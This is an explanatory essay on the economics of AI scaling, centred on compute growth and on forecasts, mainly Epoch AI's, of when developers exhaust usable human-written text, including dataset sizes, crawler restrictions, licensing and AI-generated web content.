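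Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that frontier models cost more per task because they now complete longer tasks. By its estimate, a model working at its 50 per cent time horizon costs about 3 per cent as much as a person, and that share has not risen. This is a good answer to the claim that automation will soon become unaffordable. But a Moore's law of cost would predict that the best models become cheaper per hour of human work, and they have not if the share has stayed level as tasks have grown longer.

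### What pays for the growth in training compute

The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, the speed at which each one works and the length of the run. It also equals the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Money is not a further factor alongside chips and time, because developers spend it on those. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives rates for the second way of dividing it up:

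| Leading language models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

The last two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the measured total. On a logarithmic scale, better value from chips explains about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending explains the rest. With constant spending, training compute would have doubled every 1.7 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. Because developers spent more, it has doubled more than three times as fast.

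Even the quarter that comes from chips has not been smooth. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Transistors stopped getting cheaper more than a decade ago, so most of the gain presumably comes from specialised designs and less precise arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance in an older 32-bit format, which understates the speed of modern AI training, and leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

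Developers have also trained for longer, but that can't continue indefinitely. As a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* explains, a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and so finish sooner. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of $g$ a year, and a developer can't change either once a run starts. For a run of $d$ years that must end on a given date, effective compute is proportional to $d\,g^{-d}$, which is highest when $d = 1/\ln g$. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the best length is about eight months. Companies also want to release products quickly, which favours shorter runs. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute has to come from better chips and more of them.

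### Spending and power

Alphabet alone plans $195 billion to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. If training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion after four years, three quarters of Alphabet's planned spending. Money may not be the first limit, though. In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI studied how Anthropic was paying for its expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to hold back compute growth in the near term.

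Construction and chip supply may matter sooner. The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. At the current rate, training compute grows 25-fold in that time. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much in a little over a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

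The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. At that pace of chip growth, if the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI capacity must double every year. A run that used 1 per cent of that capacity would need all of it in less than seven years, leaving none for customers. Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030, which is possible because developers can combine sites and temporarily give training a larger share of capacity. But the fivefold rate must eventually fall unless chip production grows faster.

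### Is scaling dying slowly?

Sara Hooker, who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that this spending rests on a poor assumption, because the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. If better methods keep letting small models overtake large ones, any lead a company gains by spending mainly on size will be temporary.

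These comparisons between newer and older models are weaker evidence than they look. They show that methods improved, but a larger model built with the newer methods might do even better. Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took more compute to train than GPT-3, so this small model still relied on a great deal of scaling.

The best argument against Hooker is that efficiency and scale reinforce each other. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so developers with more compute gained more from the same invention. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" and includes the compute that models use while answering. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. Hooker's examples are evidence against building ever larger models, but a company could accept them and still need more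 compute for longer training and longer reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the best scores available below fixed prices. In mathematics and programming, models under a tight budget improved about as fast as the rest, which supports Hooker. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a fixed budget levelled off. This may be because the benchmark requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and the tests of factual recall suggest that a newer model reasons better than an older one of the same size but doesn't know more.

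## How is the date at which text runs out forecast?

The best-known forecasts of when developers will run out of human-written text come from Epoch AI. Its researchers estimate the data stock, meaning all the human-written text of a given kind, and project how large training datasets will become. The forecast date is the year when the largest dataset would be as big as the stock. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by about 2026, and in 2024 they moved the most likely date to about 2028.

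The forecast date is when datasets can no longer grow by adding more human text. "Running out" is a slightly misleading name for this, because training doesn't use text up, and every developer can train its next model on the same page again.

### Why the date moved

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, counted text as high quality if it had passed a filter such as peer review, review by Wikipedia's editors or readers' votes for a link. They could not count all such text directly, so they began with three sources. They estimated that digitised books held 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers 0.6 to 1 trillion, and public computer code the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. These sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of the text in existing high-quality training datasets, and most of the rest came from the web. Scaling up to include the web text gave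 a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. The largest dataset at the time already had 2 trillion words, and datasets were growing by about 70 per cent a year, so the median forecast dates for running out of high-quality text fell in 2024, with 90 per cent ranges that ended in 2025.

This method's weakness is that the supply of books, papers and code determines how much web text counts. If those sources must make up at least 30 per cent of the total, there can be at most 2.3 words of web text for each word from them, however large the web is. For text of any quality, the same paper estimated a stock of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, which would run out between 2030 and 2050. Reaching the top of the stock estimate would require recording all of humanity's text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

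Even in 2022, the forecasters did not expect AI progress to stop on these dates. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the work, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20 per cent. They got this figure by polling some of their own team, so it is only an informed guess.

Epoch AI attributes the later date in the 2024 version to two findings. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of high-quality text about five times as large. Developers could also train models on the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

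The new forecast also assumed that demand would grow faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year, which partly offset the larger supply. A dataset that started at 2.5 trillion tokens (2 trillion words) in late 2022 would reach the new stock of roughly 300 trillion tokens in early 2028 at the new rate, rather than around the end of 2031 at the old one.

The old date was still in the news in April 2024, when *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported on headlines that the largest models could run out of new text that year. The headlines were based on Epoch AI's results in Stanford's annual AI Index. The study's leader told Quach that companies would not really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

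### How much text is on the web?

The 2024 forecast starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. The stock is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{pages} \times \text{bytes per page} \times \text{tokens per byte}$$

At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, 250 billion pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues report 510 trillion because they drew each number many times from a range of plausible values and took the median. Their 95 per cent range runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

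Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages, since Google doesn't publish the size of its index. The researchers measured how often 100 chosen words appear in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words ranged from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. The estimates also depend on where the counts come from, because Google's interface for programmers, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

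| Source of text | Stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 (range 130 to 2,100) |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach | 3,100 |

Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive of web pages that most developers use as a starting point. Its figure is the most certain of the three because anyone can download and measure the archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at more than 100 trillion tokens, which agrees with the estimate in the table. The same paper reports over 300 billion pages, while Epoch AI reports 75 billion unique addresses. The larger number presumably includes repeat visits to the same pages.

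Both Google and Common Crawl may also favour English. About 45 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while one observatory of online languages puts the share for the whole web at about 20 per cent. If the observatory is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as the estimate.

### How much of it is worth reading?

Much of the web is spam, duplicates, menus and advertising. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of it without making their models noticeably worse. Out of 510 trillion tokens, that leaves only about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text that a model has not already been trained on.

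The upper end of that range may be too high. Villalobos and colleagues found an average of about 640 tokens per page in a sample of 1,000 cleaned pages from RefinedWeb. That is a little over a third of the 1,750 tokens (7,000 bytes) per page used in the stock estimate. If the sample is typical, removing menus and other clutter would account for nearly all of a 60 per cent cut, leaving developers hardly any room to reject whole pages as badly written or repetitive.

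The forecast then accounts for training on the same text more than once. If several passes through a text teach a model as much as one pass through up to five times as much new text, the effective stock is up to five times the usable text. (A section below covers the experiments behind this adjustment.) Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Using the worst value of every factor would give 26 trillion and using the best 4,200 trillion, but the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

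The 300 trillion figure therefore counts tokens read in training, and most of those are repeat readings of the same pages. By this estimate, the public web contains fewer than 300 trillion tokens of good text.

### How fast do datasets grow?

The forecast projects demand in two ways. One extends the historical trend, in which the largest training datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from projected compute and applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

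$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}.$$

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the dataset grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, a year. This compute projection agrees closely with the historical trend in dataset size, partly because growth in compute largely drove that trend. The two methods give different dates when growth in compute slows. In the 2022 forecast for text of any quality, the historical trend gave a median date of 2032 and the compute projection gave 2040, because spending on compute could not keep rising at its earlier pace.

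The 2024 version combines the historical and compute-based projections into one distribution. The historical trend alone would leave out limits on money and chips, while the compute-based projection would assume that developers follow the compute-optimal rule, which they often don't.

### Working out the crossing date

In 2024 the largest known datasets had about 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Growth of 2.4-fold a year gives the following sizes, in trillions of tokens:

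| Year | Starting from 10 | Starting from 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 15 |
| 2025 | 24 | 36 |
| 2026 | 58 | 86 |
| 2027 | 138 | 207 |
| 2028 | 332 | 498 |

Either way, the dataset passes 300 trillion tokens within four years, in late 2027 or in 2028.

The compute formula leads to the same place. A compute-optimal run on 13 trillion tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a thousandfold in 4.3 years, to $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The formula then gives

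$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 5 \times 10^{28}}{6}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14},$$

or about 410 trillion tokens, for a model with 20 trillion parameters. Epoch AI names the same amount of compute as the most that the stock can support in a compute-optimal run, and expects developers to reach it in 2028. The effective stock implied by this calculation is nearer 400 trillion than 300 trillion, but at these growth rates the difference is worth only about four months.

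*Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the forecast, gives a range of 2026 to 2032. Uncertainty about supply accounts for only the dates from 2026 to 2029. Starting from 13 trillion tokens in 2024, a dataset growing 2.4-fold a year passes 100 trillion, the low end of the effective stock, in a little over two years and 1,000 trillion, the high end, in five. The later dates require slower growth in demand. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, compute-optimal datasets would grow only 1.7-fold a year, and would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2030 and 1,000 trillion in about 2032.

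### Overtraining brings the date forward

Developers often overtrain a model, meaning that they use more text than is compute-optimal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 read about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the usual ratio. If a developer multiplies the ratio by $k$ and keeps compute the same, the dataset grows by $\sqrt{k}$, since the model shrinks by the same factor:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,k\,C}{6}}$$

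Fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as much text. A compute-optimal dataset grows by that much in a year if compute grows fivefold a year, so text would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much text and moves the date to about 2025. Epoch AI gives the same two dates.

To find out how much overtraining makes commercial sense, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving customers. It sells $I$ tokens of output at a price of $P$ each, and demand is

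$$I = I_0\, L^{-r} P^{-h}$$

where $L$ is the model's excess loss, $I_0$ is a constant, $r$ measures how strongly customers respond to quality and $h$ how strongly they respond to price. When $r = 7$ and $h = 1.1$, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. Raising $h$ to 2 makes fivefold overtraining the best choice, because price-sensitive customers reward a model that is cheap to run. With $r = 10$ and $h = 2.4$, the best choice is about hundredfold at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and rises with compute.

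These values of $r$ and $h$ are assumptions, not measurements of real customers, so the model shows that heavy overtraining could be rational but not that companies will do it. The adjustment applies only to the compute-based projection, because the historical trend already includes overtrained models such as Llama 3 and adjusting it too would count some of the demand twice.

### Which assumptions matter?

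Because demand grows exponentially, large errors in the supply move the date surprisingly little. If the stock is $k$ times as large as expected, the crossing comes later by

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln 2.4} \text{ years}.$$

| Change in assumption | Change in stock | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Google's index is half as large | halved | 0.8 years earlier |
| Repetition is worth a factor of 2, not 5 | 2.5 times smaller | 1.0 year earlier |
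| Developers can use 40% of the web, not 10% | 4 times larger | 1.6 years later |
| The whole estimate is ten times too low | 10 times larger | 2.6 years later |

Growth of the web affects the date even less. Villalobos and colleagues allow for anything between 0 and 10 per cent a year. Some evidence supports zero growth, since earlier researchers found that the size of Google's index had fluctuated for years around a stable average. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, as most studies find that between 2 and 16 per cent of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a convenient size by dropping the least useful pages, or the measurements may miss growth outside Western countries. Even if the web grows by 10 per cent a year, a dataset that starts at 13 trillion tokens overtakes a stock of 300 trillion only about five months later than it would with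 no growth.

The growth rate of demand has a much larger effect. If datasets grew 1.7-fold a year, as estimated in 2022, instead of 2.4-fold, the crossing would come more than two years later. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on how quickly developers enlarge their datasets. That rate depends on budgets, chip supply and training methods, all of which companies can change, whereas they have little control over the size of the web.

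### Private text as a reserve

Search engines do not index a great deal of what people write in social media posts, messages and emails. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the social media part by extrapolating from individual platforms. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write on average one post and five comments a month. That comes to roughly 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion in total. Facebook receives 3.6 per cent of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, all such platforms together hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives a total of 1,370 trillion when based on Twitter, 580 trillion when based on Instagram and 140 trillion when based on Reddit, which is public and serves as a check. They take the geometric mean, 760 trillion, and claim accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

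The estimate for messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 and an average length of 5.66 words. It converts this length to 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year. The conversion seems to multiply by 0.8 words per token when it should divide. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message and raises the total to about 260 trillion a year. The error hardly matters because the forecast needs only the order of magnitude.

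Adding social media and messages could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the crossing by only about a year and a half. The delay is short because, as the table above shows, even a tenfold increase in the stock adds less than three years.

They doubt that developers could use most of this reserve. Training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages. Competing companies hold the text, so no single developer could collect it all, but one company could still gain an advantage from its own share. Facebook's posts and comments alone come to about 100 trillion raw tokens by this estimate, not far short of everything in Common Crawl. Private text may therefore affect which company runs short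 first more than it affects the date for the industry.

### Why does the International AI Safety Report say 10 trillion?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and says models already train on datasets close to that limit. This estimate is about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure for the effective stock, even though the report cites the 2024 version of Epoch AI's forecast as its source.

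Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, because 10 trillion tokens of distinct text would count as up to 50 trillion with repetition. The remaining gap is at least sixfold. In the 2024 paper, 10 trillion tokens is the approximate size of the largest datasets, not of the stock of text. It is also close to the 2022 estimate of high-quality text, which Epoch AI abandoned when filtered web text proved useful. The Safety Report's figure most likely comes from one of these two numbers.

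A limit of 10 trillion on usable public text is too low, since Llama 3 alone was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The figure also fits poorly with another forecast that Bengio and colleagues report, that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. Under the compute-optimal rule, 125 times the compute requires about 11 times the text. If datasets were already close to the limit, a lack of data would stop that growth almost immediately. An effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens leaves room for it.

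### What happens at the crossing?

After the text runs out, a developer can still add parameters and compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the benefit using the corrected Chinchilla formula and a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens. For a model that is compute-optimal for that dataset, the data term of the loss is about 0.011 and the size term about 0.013. Adding parameters can shrink the size term towards zero, which removes a little over half of the excess loss. This takes a hundred to a thousand times as much compute, compared with up to about a hundred times if text were unlimited, and progress slows until the loss levels off. The researchers think adding parameters and compute could sustain three to six more years of slowing improvement.

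Epoch AI expects developers to find other ways to improve their models before then, including synthetic data and methods that learn more from each token, because AI companies have spent far more on compute than on data, and a shortage of data would give them a strong reason to change that. This prediction is plausible, but it depends on future inventions and rests on much weaker evidence than the estimate of the stock of text.

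### Text is not manufactured like transistors

Bengio and colleagues use Moore's law as the historical parallel for a scenario in which AI progress continues at its current pace to 2030. In that scenario, the supply of data keeps growing along with compute. The supply of transistors was never a separate problem, because manufacturers built more factories when customers wanted more.

The stock of human text grows by at most about a tenth each year, and developers can't easily commission much more. A professional writer might produce a 100,000-word book in half a year, or about 250,000 tokens a year. At that rate, 400 million writers would need a year to produce another 100 trillion tokens, which is roughly the middle of the estimate for usable web text. Video is easier to produce in bulk. If the 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 all recorded continuously, they could produce about a thousand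 times as much video in one year as the web now holds, but a language model could learn very little from most of it.

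## Has the supply of human text run out?

Developers have probably not used up the usable text on the public web. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest disclosed training datasets. That is about an eighth of the effective stock, which Epoch AI estimates at 300 trillion tokens. The disclosed datasets of 2026 are also smaller than Epoch AI's forecast implied, but the companies with the most compute keep their figures secret. Meanwhile, websites are blocking the programs that collect text, and language models write a large share of new articles.

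### Disclosed datasets against the forecast

The developers of these models published the number of tokens they used in pre-training.

| Model | Developer | Release | Tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 28.5 |
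| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 32 |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3, datasets grew 50-fold in just under four years, or 2.7-fold a year. From Llama 3 to Qwen3 they grew 2.4-fold in one year, the rate in Epoch AI's forecast. Another year at that rate would have brought datasets to about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but the two 2026 models in the table used about 30 trillion each.

A shortage of good text could cause such a slowdown, but so could a decision to use more of the compute for post-training, or the limited budgets of the companies that still publish their figures. The Qwen3 figure also overstates the amount of human text, because Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of the tokens.

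The effective stock counts repeated text, so Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are a larger share of the distinct text than of the effective stock. If Qwen3 had trained only on web text, and on each page once, it would have used between 18% and 72% of the 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens.

Nobody outside the leading companies can run this test on the most important models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising, and Stanford HAI warns that actual parameter counts have probably grown. Datasets may have grown too, since companies with more compute and more money to buy text probably train on more of it. The disclosed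 figures are therefore best read as a minimum for the industry.

### What compute implies about text

Researchers can estimate training compute from a company's chips and the length of a run, even if the company publishes nothing. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The compute-optimal formula from the forecast then gives

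$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 5 \times 10^{26}}{6}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{13},$$

or about 41 trillion tokens. That is about a tenth of the 400 trillion that the same formula gives for the largest run the stock can support.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are now sparse, so each token passes through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Its pre-training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, for which the formula predicts 3.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion, about 4.5 times as many. A run with Grok 4's compute and DeepSeek-V3's ratio of tokens to active parameters would need about 180 trillion tokens.

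Heavy post-training has the opposite effect. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch had reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model works mostly on text it writes itself, so this half of the compute needs little human text. Applying the formula to only the other half gives 29 trillion tokens. Grok 4 could have used anywhere from a tenth to more than half of the effective stock, depending on which correction matters more.

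The estimate is also more than a year old. If the compute of the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year, the uncorrected formula gives about 120 trillion tokens for a run in November 2026.

### What did "peak data" mean?

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He compared data to fossil fuel and argued that pre-training as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

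An oilfield peaks when production is fastest, while much of the oil is still in the ground. Sutskever's claim that data has peaked is most plausible if it similarly means that the stock of text no longer grows enough to matter to developers. Epoch AI forecasts nearly the same thing. Developers had not necessarily used all of it, though. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens in 2024 and Qwen3 on twice as many a few months after Sutskever's talk, although models wrote some of the added text.

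Musk went further in January 2025, saying in a live interview on X that AI training had basically exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in the previous year. Taken literally, this is wrong. Llama 3, which had one of the largest disclosed datasets of 2024, was trained on less than a third of even the lowest estimate of usable web text, and no company had access to most private messages or to unscanned books. Musk may have meant that xAI and its rivals had already used all the text they thought worth using. That could be true, but outsiders can't check it without the companies' datasets and filtering rules.

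Stanford HAI describes "peak data" as the exhaustion of high-quality text, which fits Musk's claim better than Sutskever's. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, expects the problem later. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has warned of a "data wall" by the end of the decade.

### Two verdicts from Stanford

The AI Index, published in April 2026, does not endorse the claim that text has run out. It repeats Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 and stresses that the range depends on assumptions. It focuses more on quality and argues that developers now gain more from cleaning and selecting text than from collecting more of it. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, but Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks, including a school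 mathematics competition.

"Comparable" overstates the similarity. In the Index's own chart, Olmo 3 scored 78.1 per cent in that competition and Grok 4 scored 92.7, so Olmo made three times as many mistakes. Mathematics scores also depend heavily on post-training. The example is good evidence that careful selection helps a small developer, but we can't infer from it how much a frontier developer would lose by running short of text.

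Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports every five years, took a firmer position in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the study's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and expects developers to rely more on better algorithms and smaller models.

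The panel's claim is weaker than Musk's. A developer can be constrained well before the text runs out, because developers use the best pages first and each further trillion tokens is harder to find and clean. The slowdown in disclosed datasets fits this account. But the twelve conclusions include no estimate of how much text is left. One of the panel's twelve members, Sara Hooker, had also argued against scaling earlier, for reasons that had little to do with a shortage of text.

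### Websites that bar crawlers

Text can become unavailable before anyone has trained on it. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask that crawlers, the programs that collect pages, stay away from some or all of the site, though compliance is voluntary. The owner can also forbid crawling or AI training in the site's terms of service.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured how quickly such restrictions were spreading across about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the domains that contribute the most text with 10,000 chosen at random, and archived copies showed how each site's rules changed over time. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt files came to bar at least 5 per cent of all the tokens in C4, and at least 28 per cent of those from the most important and actively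 maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4.

If the same shares applied to the whole stock of text, losing 5 per cent would bring the forecast date forward by about three weeks, losing 28 per cent by four and a half months, and losing 45 per cent by eight months. The loss of quality may matter more, since well-maintained sites supply much of the best text. The restrictions also put new companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that copied a site in 2022 still has the old pages, while a new competitor that respects the restrictions can't get them.

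Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on the AI Index, argues that data holders have responded to AI companies' unrestricted data collection by replacing open access with negotiated, often exclusive deals.

### Lawsuits and licences

Copyright law affects how much text developers can use and what it costs. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles.

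The settlement works out to 2.4 cents a token, assuming 125,000 tokens per book. At that price, a dataset as large as Llama 3's would cost $360 billion, more than any developer could pay. But the settlement compensated authors for piracy, so it did not set a normal price for text. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer can buy a printed copy for a few dollars and scan it. Lawsuits of this kind therefore make piracy expensive but still leave developers a way to use books.

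Publishers have also begun to sell access. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, agreed in May 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for training, and Stanford HAI reports that Meta was discussing similar deals with news organisations by the middle of that year. These licences can add little to the total supply. Ten million articles of 1,000 tokens each would come to 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training data. The licences do give developers recent, well-edited text and protection from a lawsuit.

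### How much of the web do models write?

A 2022 report from Europol, the European police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The best recent measurements are much lower and depend heavily on which pages researchers count.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about half of new English-language articles are AI-generated. Graphite, a marketing company, drew 55,400 articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each article through three commercial AI detectors, counted it as AI-generated if the detector classified most of the text that way, and averaged the three results. The AI-generated share rose from almost nothing to 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It reached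 49.6 per cent in early 2025 and has hardly changed since, standing at 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite tested the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, and each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent as AI-written. Graphite then had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and each detector missed fewer than 2 per cent of these on average. Correcting for both kinds of error changes the latest result by only about 0.3 percentage points.

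Errors that Graphite did not measure could be larger. Its test articles came straight from a model, but many real articles are a mixture, since a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out. Graphite did not check how well the detectors handle AI drafts that people have revised. If more writers now revise AI drafts, or if newer models are harder to detect, the true share of AI articles could still be rising despite the apparent plateau. Graphite's own hypothesis is that publishers lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results.

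The sample also leaves out most kinds of page. It includes only English articles and lists of at least 100 words whose pages carry a publication date and a label identifying them as articles. The AI Index nevertheless cites an older version of the study, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, as evidence about "newly published online content" in general. That version used a single detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles as AI-generated, and its estimates were on average 3.3 percentage points higher than the newer version's.

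The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) counted pages of every kind. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch. That is fairly close to Graphite's figures, which average about 40 per cent over the same years, including the early months when AI articles were rare.

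AI text is also more common on some kinds of website than others. In January 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of it on 9.4 per cent of .com pages and 4.6 per cent of .org pages, but on only about 1 per cent of university and US government pages. The detector had also flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so most of the university and government pages it flagged may be false alarms.

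Machine-written pages leave the older human ones in place, so they affect the existing stock less than its growth. If developers filtered out the 10 per cent of pages that Pew flagged, and those pages were of average length, the forecast date would come about six weeks earlier. If models write half of each year's new articles, new human text accumulates about half as fast as a simple page count suggests. Developers also have to find and remove the machine-written pages, or accept some risk of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train on other models' output.

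### The shortage is worse in Chinese

Text can be scarce in a particular language even when the worldwide total is large. The internet tracker W3Techs puts Chinese at 1.3 per cent of web content, compared with 49 per cent for English, 6 per cent for Spanish and 5 per cent for Japanese, according to Stan. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, so 1.3 per cent would be 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese. If developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of that, they have between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion.

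The estimate based on W3Techs data may be too low, since W3Techs counts websites rather than words. Chinese makes up around 5 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, which would give roughly 3 to 10 trillion usable tokens. Even 10 trillion is far below the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, so Chinese developers have to train largely on other languages. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages.

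Chinese companies have built some of the strongest open models anyway, which suggests that much of what a model learns from English carries over to Chinese. But a model can't learn knowledge written only in Chinese from English text. Much of that knowledge is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which Stan reports do not share data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, train their own models and could have an advantage that no other company can buy.

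In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. These datasets could make models more useful to Chinese industry, but they are unlikely to replace the everyday writing that people post on closed platforms. Chinese publishers have also begun adding their own bans on AI training.

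## How much more can be learned from the same text?

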